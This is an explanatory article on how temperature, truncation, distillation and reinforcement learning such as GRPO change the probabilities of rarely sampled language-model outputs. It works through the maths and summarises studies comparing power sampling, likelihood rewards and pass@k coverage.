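# How distillation and reinforcement learning reshape rarely sampled outputs in language models

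## Token probabilities, temperature and training methods

A large language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible continuation. The text is made of tokens, which are often words or parts of words, from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. Developers first train a model to predict the next token across a very large corpus, a stage called pretraining. They then usually train it further by reinforcement learning, which rewards some of its responses over others, or by distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another.

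Nobody will ever see almost all of the possible responses to a prompt, because the model gives each of them a tiny probability. The later stages of training change these probabilities along with those of common responses, and the effect often resembles lowering the temperature, a sampling setting, to favour likely tokens over unlikely ones. If the resemblance were complete, training would only shrink the tail (the tokens or responses outside the few most probable). But training might also rearrange the tail, raising some rare outputs above others. Distinguishing these effects requires knowing exactly what temperature does.

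### From logits to the probability of a response

At each step the network computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, describes the last stage of that computation: the network compresses the whole context into one vector of roughly a thousand to ten thousand numbers, every token has its own vector of the same length, and the logit is the inner product of the two. Logits can be any real numbers. A function called the softmax turns them into probabilities:

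p(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

Here z_v is the logit of token v, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Exponentials are always positive, so no token has a probability of exactly zero. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so only the gaps between logits matter. The gap between two tokens' logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities.

Generation goes one token at a time. A program called the decoder picks a token, appends it to the context, and the network computes a fresh set of logits. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is therefore a product:

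p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

A response's probability is the product of its tokens' conditional probabilities, so it shrinks quickly as the response gets longer. If the most probable token has probability 0.60 at each of ten steps, the response made of those tokens has a probability of about 0.006. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens also allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible continuations of twenty tokens (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026, *The Token Not Taken*). Whole responses therefore usually have low probabilities, and a low probability is more informative for a single token. The mode of a distribution is its most probable item, and a response built from the modal token at each step need not be the modal response to the prompt.

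### Temperature and the order test

Temperature is a number T by which the decoder divides every logit before the softmax:

p_T(v) = exp(z_v / T) / Σ_u exp(z_u / T)

Dividing logits by the temperature T is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to one, because a logit is the logarithm of a probability plus a constant. At T = 1, the probabilities don't change. At T = 0.5, the power is 2. For a five-token vocabulary with probabilities 0.60, 0.25, 0.10, 0.04 and 0.01, this means squaring each probability and dividing by the sum of the squares, 0.4342.

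| Token | T = 2 | T = 1 | T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.410 | 0.60 | 0.829 |
| B | 0.264 | 0.25 | 0.144 |
| C | 0.167 | 0.10 | 0.023 |
| D | 0.106 | 0.04 | 0.0037 |
| E | 0.053 | 0.01 | 0.00023 |

Halving the temperature lowers token E's probability from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 4,300, while token A's rises by less than 50%. A temperature change that moderately affects the most likely tokens can change the probability of rare tokens by a very large factor.

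The entropy of the distribution, −Σ p(v) log p(v), measures how spread out it is. Here it falls from about 1.06 to 0.54, using natural logarithms. Any change that moves probability from less likely to more likely outputs is a sharpening. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) shows that, of all distributions over the vocabulary, the one given by the temperature formula maximises the average logit plus T times the entropy. T therefore sets how much weight entropy has relative to the average logit.

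Two facts follow from the formula. The first is that temperature raises every ratio of probabilities to the power 1/T:

p_T(a) / p_T(b) = (p(a) / p(b))^(1/T)

Token A starts out 60 times as likely as token E and ends up 3,600 times as likely. Temperature never changes how tokens rank by probability at a given step. A ratio above one stays above one when raised to any positive power, so if A is more likely than B at T = 1, it is also more likely at any other positive temperature, such as 0.1 or 10.

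A simple test is to rank the tokens by probability in the same context before and after training. If any two have swapped places, temperature alone cannot explain the change. But an unchanged order does not show that the change was equivalent to a new temperature. For example, training might turn the T = 1 column above into 0.80, 0.10, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01, which keeps the order intact. The ratio of A to B would then require a temperature of about 0.42 and the ratio of B to C one of about 1.8, so no single temperature could produce both. A stricter test is to check whether all the gaps between log-probabilities changed by the same factor.

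Hydari and Iqbal point out that batching, numerical precision and other details of how a provider runs a model can slightly shift token probabilities even for an identical prompt. When two tokens with nearly equal probabilities swap order, the test may therefore be detecting noise. Such near-ties are presumably common far down the tail. The guarantee also applies only to tokens at a single step, and applying temperature token by token is not the same as sharpening the probabilities of whole responses.

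### Decoding rules and pass@k

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. It is the limit of temperature sampling as the temperature T goes to zero. Sampling at exactly T = 0 would require dividing by zero, so software that accepts T = 0 usually switches to greedy decoding.

Truncation sets the probability of some tail tokens to zero. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. Top-p (nucleus) sampling does the same with the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, so the number kept varies with the context. For the five tokens at T = 1, setting k = 3 or p = 0.9 happens to give the same result, leaving A, B and C with probabilities of about 0.63, 0.26 and 0.11. These tokens keep their order and their ratios. A lower temperature would also keep the order, but it would change the ratios and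 make D and E rarer rather than impossible.

Researchers often judge models by more than one sample. Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k sampled responses, and it depends heavily on the tail. If token E is the right answer to a problem and the other four are wrong, the chance of at least one right answer in a hundred samples is 63 per cent at T = 1 and about 2 per cent at T = 0.5. Greedy decoding would not reveal this difference, because it gives a wrong answer in both cases.

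### The training methods

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same procedure as pretraining, but on a smaller, chosen set of texts, such as good answers to typical requests. At each position, training raises the probability of the token that appears in the text. Because the probabilities must sum to one, the combined probability of the other tokens falls.

Reinforcement learning trains a model on responses it has sampled itself, called rollouts. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses, developers train a second model to predict which responses people prefer, and its predictions serve as the reward. The training objective normally also penalizes moving far from the base model, meaning the model as it was before this stage of training. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the preference model with a program that checks whether an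 answer is right, which is possible in areas like mathematics and coding.

A common algorithm for RLVR is GRPO (group relative policy optimization). For each prompt, it samples a group of responses and compares each one's reward with the group's average. Suppose two of eight responses are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25, so each correct response has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25, before any further scaling. The update raises the probability of tokens in responses with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of tokens in those with a negative advantage.

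Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher. The simplest method is to fine-tune the student on responses generated by the teacher. The student learns from one sampled token per position, so at a step like the example above, token E would appear in about one text in a hundred. If the developers have access to the teacher's probabilities, the student can instead learn from the distribution at each position, which includes E's probability of 0.01. In on-policy distillation, the student generates the text and the teacher scores it, typically by supplying its own probabilities for the student's tokens.

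Matching one distribution to another requires a measure of mismatch, and the usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which comes in two directions. With P for the teacher and Q for the student:

forward KL = Σ P(v) log (P(v) / Q(v))

reverse KL = Σ Q(v) log (Q(v) / P(v))

Forward KL averages over the teacher's probabilities, so it grows large when the student gives almost no probability to a token that the teacher uses. Reverse KL averages over the student's probabilities, so it penalises the student for producing what the teacher would not. If the teacher gives a token probability 0.01 and the student gives it 0.0001, that token contributes about 0.046 to forward KL and about −0.00046 to reverse KL. Pretraining also amounts to minimising a forward KL, with the corpus in the teacher's place. Aboulalaâ stresses that this objective is asymmetric, because it forces the model to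 cover whatever the corpus contains but does not directly penalise it for giving probability to text that the corpus lacks.

### Why rare outputs matter

An output with a probability of one in a million has a 63 per cent chance of appearing at least once in a million samples, and is nearly certain to appear in ten million. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) argues that large-scale use can turn low-probability harmful outputs into "eventual certainties", while testers cannot feasibly measure probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹ by plain sampling. The probability that matters is usually the total for a class of responses, such as all those that contain working instructions for a weapon, rather than the probability of one exact response.

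Longer responses are also more likely to contain an implausible token. If such tokens together hold 3 per cent of the probability at each step, as Aboulalaâ supposes, a 500-token response will almost certainly contain at least one. Because the model conditions on everything already written, one such token can derail the rest of the response.

### Errors in the tail before further training

Pretrained models were already known in 2022 to be unreliable in the tail, so a later change in the order of rare outputs is not necessarily a distortion. In *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022) used an artificial language because nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence. They trained a GPT-2-type network on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated its output at a temperature of 0.85 as a language whose sentence probabilities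 they could compute exactly. They then trained new models on a million sentences of this language and compared the models' estimates with the true probabilities of 500,000 unseen sentences.

The models underestimated the probability of most unseen sentences, and the rarer the sentence, the worse the underestimate. Over the course of 30 million training sentences, the error fell and then levelled off. To find which sequences received the missing probability, LeBrun and colleagues damaged the test sentences step by step, swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing tokens up to thirty times. The model assigned too much probability to the damaged sequences. It also ranked sequences wrongly, because when two sequences had the same low true probability, it tended to favour the garbled one.

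It is less clear how far this applies to real pretrained models. LeBrun and colleagues found the same underestimation in OpenAI's pretrained GPT-2 models, but they tested those models only after fine-tuning them on the artificial language. They also acknowledge that a language generated by a network probably has less structure than a human one.

*Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) treats a model's distribution as a smoothed version of the one it should have learned, with excess probability spread over tokens that should have almost none. Truncation during decoding is then a way to remove the excess. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) identifies the softmax bottleneck as a likely cause. The context vector has far fewer entries than the vocabulary has tokens, so the network cannot set each logit independently, and some probabilities will inevitably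 be wrong. The paper's proposed sampling method can reject a token while keeping a less probable one, which a probability cut-off cannot do. If that diagnosis is right, part of the order in a base model's tail is an artefact of its output layer. The order test can then show that training did something other than lower the temperature, but not that the new order is worse.

Increasing model size does not clearly fix errors in the low-probability tail of the token distribution. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, compared the entropy of model-generated text with the models' log loss on human text (the average negative log-probability they assign to it). The two are equal in a well-calibrated model. In base models of up to 72 billion parameters, entropy was too high and rose as generation went on. The error hardly shrank with model size on the two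 text datasets (scaling exponent about −0.05) but shrank faster on code (about −0.3). Cao and colleagues explain the difference with a simplified model in which generation goes off course whenever it produces a token that occurred only once in training. Text has a heavier tail of rare items than code, so more data keeps adding items that occur only once. This is indirect evidence about the tail, because entropy is an aggregate measure and the rare-token explanation comes from the simplified model.

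In the same experiments, lowering the temperature to between 0.95 and 0.8 reduced entropy and raised the log loss on human text. Instruction tuning, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, did the same, which was an early hint that training resembles a change in temperature. But entropy and log loss are both averages, and two models can match on both while ranking their unlikely tokens quite differently.

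*Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) reports more favourable results from comparing models' next-token distributions with the frequencies in the training corpus. For all but the smallest models, the most common outcome is a nearly perfect fit. Poor fits tend to occur in contexts that are rare in the corpus, where the model is usually uncertain rather than confidently wrong. However, the paper measures fit by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. If a model gives a token a probability of 10⁻⁴ when its corpus frequency is 10⁻⁶, it is wrong by a factor of 100, but the distance grows by only about 0.0001.

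## When reinforcement learning acts like a lower temperature

The effect of lowering the temperature depends only on the probabilities a model already assigns. The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on a reward, so the two can match only if the reward follows those probabilities in a particular way. This condition is exact for idealised training that finds the best trade-off between earning reward and staying close to the base model. Real training departs from this ideal, but the ideal makes precise the claim that reinforcement learning only sharpens the base model's distribution, and helps identify what evidence would count against it.

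### The optimum of KL-regularised training

Take one prompt, and let p(y) be the base model's probability for a response y, q(y) the trained model's probability and r(y) the reward. The training objective is

J(q) = Σ q(y) r(y) − β Σ q(y) log (q(y) / p(y))

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the reverse KL divergence, with the base model in the teacher's place, and the positive number β sets how heavily the objective penalises it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) finds the maximum with a Lagrange multiplier λ, which keeps the probabilities summing to one. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each q(y) is zero:

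r(y) − β (log (q(y) / p(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

So log (q(y) / p(y)) equals r(y)/β plus a constant that is the same for every response. Taking exponentials gives

q*(y) = p(y) exp(r(y) / β) / Z

where Z is the sum of p(y) exp(r(y) / β) over all responses. Ideal training therefore multiplies each response's base probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales. If one response earns a reward of 1 and another earns 0, the odds between them shift by a factor of 7.4 at β = 0.5 and by about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

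The same result follows without calculus. An identity in *A Probability–Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (2024) implies that J(q) equals β log Z minus β times the KL divergence of q from q*. That divergence is never negative and is zero only when q equals q*, so only q* maximizes J. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior, the exponentiated reward as the evidence and the trained model as the posterior.

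The formula has little empirical content as a claim about training unless the reward is fixed independently of the tuned model. As *A Probability–Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* points out, any tuned model is exactly optimal under a "secret" reward constructed from the model itself, β log (q(y) / p(y)) plus a constant.

The comparison with temperature is easiest to see in the gap between the log-probabilities of two responses a and b:

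log q*(a) − log q*(b) = log p(a) − log p(b) + (r(a) − r(b)) / β

Sharpening by a power multiplies the difference in log probability between any two responses by the same number, while reinforcement learning adds a reward difference to it. They change every pair of responses in the same way only if the reward is a multiple of log p(y), plus a constant.

### A reward equal to log-likelihood

Suppose that the reward is the base model's own log-likelihood, r(y) = log p(y). Then exp(r(y) / β) is p(y) raised to the power 1/β, and the optimum is

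q*(y) ∝ p(y)^(1 + 1/β)

This is exactly a power distribution, obtained by raising the probability of each whole response to a power above 1 and renormalising. The power is 2 at β = 1 and 4 at β = 1/3. However small β is, the rank order of responses doesn't change and the tail only shrinks.

Short responses tend to be more probable to begin with, and sharpening with a power distribution over whole responses enlarges their advantage. For example, a one-token reply with probability 0.001 is about 38 times as likely as a particular hundred-token answer whose tokens average a probability of 0.9. With a power of 4, it becomes about two million times as likely.

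### Raters who favour familiar text

Human raters may unintentionally reward an assistant partly for the log-likelihood of its own responses. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) attribute much of the loss of diversity after alignment training to "typicality bias", annotators' systematic preference for familiar text. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) summarises their evidence as a tendency to favour responses with a higher base-model likelihood, even among responses matched on correctness.

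Write the reward as u(y) + α log p(y), where u(y) is the quality that raters are supposed to judge and α measures the bias. Substituting this into the optimum gives

q*(y) ∝ p(y)^(1 + α/β) exp(u(y) / β)

The power is 1 + α/β, so even a weak bias sharpens the distribution strongly if the penalty is also weak. With α = 0.1, the power is 2 at β = 0.1 and 6 at β = 0.02. When a prompt has many equally good answers, such as a request for a joke, u(y) is the same for all of them, so their relative probabilities depend only on familiarity and again follow an exact power distribution. When quality differs, the second factor can still make a better but rarer response more likely than a more familiar one.

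Collecting more preferences wouldn't remove the effect, because a reward model that predicted the raters perfectly would reproduce their bias. But the assumption that the bias is proportional to log-likelihood is strong. Taken literally, it implies that raters favour very short replies, so it presumably holds at best among responses of similar length. Further training also doesn't always concentrate the distribution. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* finds that supervised fine-tuning can leave a model either less or more diverse than its target, depending on the model and dataset.

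An early result on RLHF fits this picture. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues reported that a single temperature adjustment largely corrected the calibration of an RLHF model. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers to which it gives a probability of 70% are right about 70% of the time. If training had raised the probability of each short answer to some power, a temperature equal to that power would completely undo the change. But calibration depends mostly on answers with sizeable probabilities, so correcting it doesn't show whether the unlikely answers kept their order. A similar attempt in later work to undo RLVR training with temperature succeeded only in small part.

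### A reward for right answers only

In RLVR the reward is typically 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so every right response gets a factor of exp(1/β) and every wrong one a factor of 1. This changes the probability of right responses relative to wrong ones, but the probability ratio between any two right responses, or any two wrong ones, stays the same.

The five probabilities from the earlier temperature example can also represent five whole responses, of which A and D are correct. With β = 0.5, the weights of A and D grow by a factor of 7.389 before rescaling.

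| Response | Correct? | Base model | Right-or-wrong reward, β = 0.5 | Power of 2 (T = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.60 | 0.871 | 0.829 |
| B | no | 0.25 | 0.049 | 0.144 |
| C | no | 0.10 | 0.020 | 0.023 |
| D | yes | 0.04 | 0.058 | 0.0037 |
| E | no | 0.01 | 0.0020 | 0.00023 |

Response D rises from 0.040 to 0.058 and overtakes both B and C, while the rest of the tail shrinks. D's ratio to A stays at 1 to 15, whereas squaring the probabilities would make it 1 to 225. The two sharpened distributions have almost the same entropy, about 0.52 and 0.54, although D is nearly sixteen times as likely after the reward as after squaring. The two models would look very similar to anyone who measured only entropy or only the probability of the top response.

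A right response overtakes a wrong one when 1/β exceeds the gap between their log-probabilities under the base model. D overtakes B when β falls below about 0.55. As β approaches zero, the probability of a wrong response also approaches zero, and the optimum approaches the base model's distribution conditional on being right, with A at 0.9375 and D at 0.0625. In the ideal case, then, even very strong optimisation does not put all the probability on the most probable right answer. At β = 0 this is no longer guaranteed, because every distribution over right answers earns the same reward.

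This has a consequence for pass@k. If the base model's chance of a right response is s, the ideal trained model's chance is

s′ = s exp(1/β) / (s exp(1/β) + 1 − s)

which is larger than s whenever s lies strictly between 0 and 1. In the example it rises from 0.64 to 0.93. So pass@k on the training problems cannot fall at any k. A power distribution offers no such protection, since it lowers the chance of success on any problem whose right answers all sit in the tail. A fall in pass@k at large k is therefore a sign that training has done something other than reach this optimum.

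### Sharpening tokens and sharpening responses

A decoder applies temperature to one token at a time, while the optimum above is defined over whole responses. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, call it a common misconception that sharpening each token's distribution is the same as sharpening the distribution over responses. They show the difference with a two-token example. After rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one, the possible responses are ab, with probability 0.44, and ba and bb, with probability 0.28 each.

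Squaring the whole-response probabilities gives 0.1936, 0.0784 and 0.0784, and rescaling them raises the probability of ab from 0.44 to 0.55. Decoding at T = 0.5 instead squares and rescales the probabilities at each token. For the first token, a has a probability of 0.44 and b has 0.56, so a drops to 0.38. Since a always leads to b, the response ab also has a probability of 0.38. Squaring here raises the probability of the most probable response when applied to whole responses, but lowers it when applied to tokens.

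Token b has the higher total probability, but that probability is split between two continuations. In general, the power distribution raises the probability of each complete response to a power and then adds up the results for all the responses a token leads to, whereas token-level temperature adds up the probabilities first and then raises the total to the power. The power distribution therefore favours tokens with a few highly probable continuations. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) reports another form of this relation from Ji and colleagues, in which each next-token distribution under the power distribution is a low-temperature distribution multiplied by a factor for the quality of what follows.

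This complicates the order test, because token-level temperature never changes the order of tokens but can change the order of responses. At T = 0.25 in the example, ab falls to 0.28 while ba and bb rise to 0.36 each. Response-level sharpening preserves the order of responses, but it raises a from 0.44 to 0.55, which puts a ahead of b. If two tokens swap places after training, token-level temperature cannot fully explain the change, but a power distribution over responses still can.

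A right-or-wrong reward also reorders tokens. The optimal policy multiplies each token's base probability by the average of exp(reward/β) over the base model's continuations from that token. A rare token rises if the text that follows it usually ends in a right answer. Both mechanisms can thus promote an unlikely token because of what comes after it, but this one favors correct continuations rather than probable ones.

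### Power sampling against GRPO

If reinforcement learning mainly produces a power distribution, then drawing samples from a power distribution of the base model should do as well with no training. Karan and Du tested this. Direct sampling is impossible, because the normalising constant is a sum over all responses, so they used the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which needs only ratios. The algorithm holds a draft, picks a random position in it, and has the model rewrite everything from there on. It then accepts the new version with a probability of

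min(1, [p(new)^4 × g(old | new)] / [p(old)^4 × g(new | old)])

where g is the probability of proposing one version from the other. Karan and Du used a power of 4, extended the response in blocks of 192 tokens, and attempted ten rewrites per block.

They compared the results with GRPO models trained on MATH, a set of competition problems. MATH500 is a 500-problem test drawn from the same set, and HumanEval is a programming test. The figures are percentages of problems solved with one response.

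| Model and test | Base | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

On MATH500, power sampling recovered about 87% of GRPO's gain for both Qwen models. Ordinary low-temperature sampling alone recovered 67% for the mathematical model and 54% for the general one. Sharpening can therefore produce much of GRPO's gain on this test. Some of that gain may come simply from avoiding implausible tokens that derail a long answer.

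Power sampling's largest advantage over GRPO, nearly 60 points on HumanEval with Phi-3.5-mini, is much less informative because GRPO made that model worse at programming than the base model and barely better at mathematics. Power sampling also requires more computation. On MATH500, it generated nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

Karan and Du also compared the average log-likelihood of each method's responses under the base model. GRPO's scores were heavily concentrated at the highest peak, while power sampling's were more spread out. Power sampling beat GRPO on pass@k for every k above 1 and matched the base model at large k. So the GRPO-trained model's distribution was narrower than the power distribution meant to describe it, at least at the power of 4 and with the approximate sampler they used.

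Later samplers target the same distribution more efficiently. *Power-SMC* (2026) reports results at least as good as Karan and Du's algorithm in 13 of 16 model-benchmark combinations, at 7 to 40 times the speed. *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026) starts the rewrites at high-entropy positions instead of random ones and reports further improvement.

Power sampling did less well on harder problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, used 120 problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. GRPO raised the share of problems that Qwen3-4B-Base solved with one response from 10.0% to 19.3%. Power sampling, again with a power of 4, scored 9.6% on the 2024 problems and 13.8% on the 2025 problems, while greedy decoding of the same base model scored 16.7% and 13.3% respectively. On MATH500, power sampling beat ordinary sampling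 by only 2.4 to 3.5 points across three base models, and GRPO stayed about 10 points ahead. This study's ordinary sampling already used a temperature of 0.6 and nucleus sampling at 0.95, so its baseline included some of the sharpening that Karan and Du counted as a gain.

The sampler only approximates the power distribution, and does so less well for long responses, so these results do not refute the distribution itself. On AIME, the share of responses with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4% under power sampling, and the share ending in repetition roughly doubled. Endless repetition is a plausible failure for a method that favors high-likelihood responses, but the sampler may also have had too few steps to move away from a bad draft.

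In another intervention, Zhang and colleagues ran both models at each step and compared their most probable tokens. If the tokens matched, they sampled from the base model. Otherwise, they inserted the GRPO model's token. They did this at only about 4% of positions, yet the hybrid solved 18.4% of the problems and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Each inserted token also changed the context for every later token, and the hybrid's responses were nearly twice as long as the base model's.

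Part of the gain came from the first word, since forcing the base model to open with "Alright", as the GRPO model does, was enough to raise its score to 13.2%. To separate the effect of the GRPO model's choices from the effect of not sampling, the researchers kept this opening and inserted the base model's own most probable token at the points of disagreement. That scored 14.7%, well below the 18.4% from the GRPO model's tokens. Using the base model's top token at these points therefore recovered only a little of the difference. The rest required changing which token was most probable, which lowering the token-level temperature cannot do.

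### Training for likelihood and training for correctness

A trained model and a sampler can differ in both their target distribution and how they reach it. In *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) isolated the effect of the target by using reinforcement learning in both cases. They rewarded one set of models for correct answers and another for the log-likelihood of their responses under the base model. The second set had no KL penalty, so an ideally trained model would always give the base model's most probable response. They also trained models towards power distributions and towards mixtures of the two aims. They trained all the models on mathematics problems and evaluated them at a temperature of 1.

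The results below are for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH500 and Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the 2024 AIME problems. Each pair gives pass@1 and pass@16 as percentages. "Best" is the checkpoint chosen by early stopping, and "last" is the checkpoint at the end of training.

| Method | Llama, MATH500 | Qwen3, AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 38.2 / 76.3 | 29.5 / 45.6 |
| Power sampling, power of 4 | 46.3 / 72.2 | 27.6 / 52.2 |
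| Log-likelihood reward, best | 40.9 / 79.5 | 35.4 / 60.0 |
| Log-likelihood reward, last | 1.9 / 2.7 | 12.0 / 23.3 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, last | 51.5 / 76.9 | 40.9 / 66.7 |

Rewarding likelihood improved the models at first and then made them much worse. The reward kept rising as they got worse, so the problem was the reward, not the optimiser. Responses became shorter and entropy fell as training went on, as the length effect in a power distribution predicts. Mittal and colleagues checked this explanation by computing the likelihood over a fixed number of tokens, so that stopping early brought no advantage. With this change, the Llama model finished at 44.5% on MATH500 instead of 1.9%.

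They conclude that sampling methods benefit from likelihood partly because they have too little computing power to optimise it fully. This is in tension with the claim that better samplers reveal more of the base model's ability. The disagreement probably arises from differences in how strongly the methods sharpen the distribution and how freely response length can vary. Mild sharpening, training the Qwen3 model towards a power of 1.25, raised its AIME 2024 score to 35.2%, while a power of 4 lowered it to 23.0%.

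The power-sampling figures in this comparison may be too low. With a power of 1, the sampler should reproduce the base model. In the paper's tables, however, it scored 30.5% on MATH500 with the Llama model, compared with 38.2% for ordinary sampling, and 22.4% on AIME 2024, compared with 29.5%. The implementation apparently lowered scores by several points even without sharpening. This weakens the comparison with samplers, but not the comparison between the two trained models, which share a training method and differ in the reward.

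Training with right-or-wrong rewards raised pass@16 by 21 points on AIME 2024, which has only thirty problems, but by less than one point for the Llama model on MATH500. Sixteen samples will usually miss a solution that the base model finds once in several hundred attempts, so we can't tell from either figure what happened to such solutions.

### Coverage at large k

The best-known evidence for the sharpening view comes from tests with many more samples per problem (k). In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with their RLVR counterparts on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better when k was small, but the base models overtook them as k grew into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 points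 higher than its trained version at k = 128. On AIME 2024, the base models could solve almost every problem that their trained versions could.

Lucky guesses could inflate pass@k, because a model may reach the right number through bad reasoning. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the responses to the hardest problems the models had solved on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The base model produced at least one correct chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model did so for 23 of 25. The same crossover appeared on programming problems, where tests are hard to pass by guessing.

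The crossover is evidence of narrowing, but perfectly optimizing a right-or-wrong reward would not cause it on the training problems, because the chance of success would rise on every one that the base model can solve at all. Success could still fall on test problems, since a change that helps on one problem can hurt on another. But in one of Yue and colleagues' runs, pass@256 steadily declined on the training set itself, while pass@1 rose from 26.1% to 42.5%. More problems also ended up with no successes at all. Training had evidently removed some right answers along with the wrong ones.

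Yue and colleagues also tested whether raising the temperature could reverse the narrowing. They raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its output entropy matched the base model's at T = 0.6. If training had only lowered the temperature of each token's distribution, this would have restored the base model's distribution and pass@k curve. Pass@k improved slightly but remained below the base model's, so lower entropy explains only some of the lost coverage. The rest must come from a change that a single temperature setting cannot undo, such as a different probability ranking of tokens, uneven sharpening across contexts, or sharpening of whole responses.

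The effect of the KL penalty also differed from the ideal. Adding one with β = 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much worse. At that value, the odds between a right and a wrong response can change by a factor of exp(1000) at the optimum, so the penalty hardly constrains correctness. It should still have favoured keeping the base model's probability ratios among right answers. Coverage was lower with the penalty, which is a reason not to treat the formula as a description of what the algorithms do.

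Yue and colleagues' most direct argument that training adds nothing new is based on perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. They took two AIME problems, sampled 16 responses to each from a base model and its trained version, and computed each response's perplexity under the base model. The trained model's responses fell in the lower part of the perplexity range of the base model's responses. This suggests the base model would readily produce such text.

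But two problems are a very small sample, and an average over tokens can hide a few unlikely choices. Suppose the base model gives 40 tokens in a 1,000-token response a probability of 0.1 instead of 0.9. The perplexity rises by only about 9%, while the probability of the whole response falls by a factor of about 10³⁸. Changes at 4% of positions, the proportion at which Zhang and colleagues inserted tokens, could therefore have little effect on a perplexity test. Sharpening and training with a right-or-wrong reward also both draw on responses that the base model already produces, so low perplexity cannot be used to tell them apart.

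### Reinforcement learning early in pretraining

The narrowing may depend on what a model has learned before reinforcement learning begins. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model from scratch on 50 billion tokens and applied GRPO to checkpoints along the way. At a checkpoint with only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, GRPO raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18% and also substantially raised pass@8 and pass@32.

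The result was different when Bansal and colleagues followed the usual order of training, fine-tuning a checkpoint on worked solutions before applying GRPO. Fine-tuning raised both pass@1 and pass@32. GRPO then raised pass@1 further but slightly lowered pass@32. The researchers suggest that the model had already seen solutions to the same questions during fine-tuning, so reinforcement learning refined those solutions rather than discovering others. On this account, sharpening results from the order of training rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

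The result shows that coverage can increase, but it is weak evidence about the far tail, because Bansal and colleagues sampled at most 32 responses per problem and Yue and colleagues often saw the base model overtake the trained model only beyond that. The untrained checkpoints also needed eight worked examples in the prompt, while the trained models received none, so some of the improvement may come from learning the answer format. Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some runs failed to improve at all, and the reported figures exclude them.

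The proposed explanation also does not easily account for Yue and colleagues' mathematics experiments, in which they applied reinforcement learning directly to pretrained models, without fine-tuning, and still found the crossover. Those models' pretraining data may already have contained many worked solutions and so had the same effect as fine-tuning, but neither paper tests this. Alternatively, an early checkpoint may solve so few problems reliably that training could improve results substantially at every k, and narrowing would appear later or at larger k.

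Bansal and colleagues also found that the base model's pass@k predicted its pass@k after reinforcement learning. Gains were weaker on the harder MATH problems, and adding mathematical text to pretraining increased the gains more than quadrupling the model's size did. So even where training widened coverage, the gains depended on what the base model could already do some of the time. The optimum implies the same, since multiplying a very small probability by a fixed factor leaves it small.

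### Where the dispute stands

If the claim that reinforcement learning only sharpens means that it acts like a lower token-level temperature, the claim is false for the RLVR models that researchers have tested closely. Matching the base model's entropy did not restore its coverage, and recovering most of the accuracy gain required different top tokens. The claim can also mean that trained models resemble a power distribution over whole responses. Karan and Du's results make this a fair approximation for accuracy on MATH500. It does much worse on AIME, although imperfect samplers account for an unknown part of the shortfall. A model that Mittal and colleagues optimised for likelihood alone also ended up far from anything a right-or-wrong reward produces.

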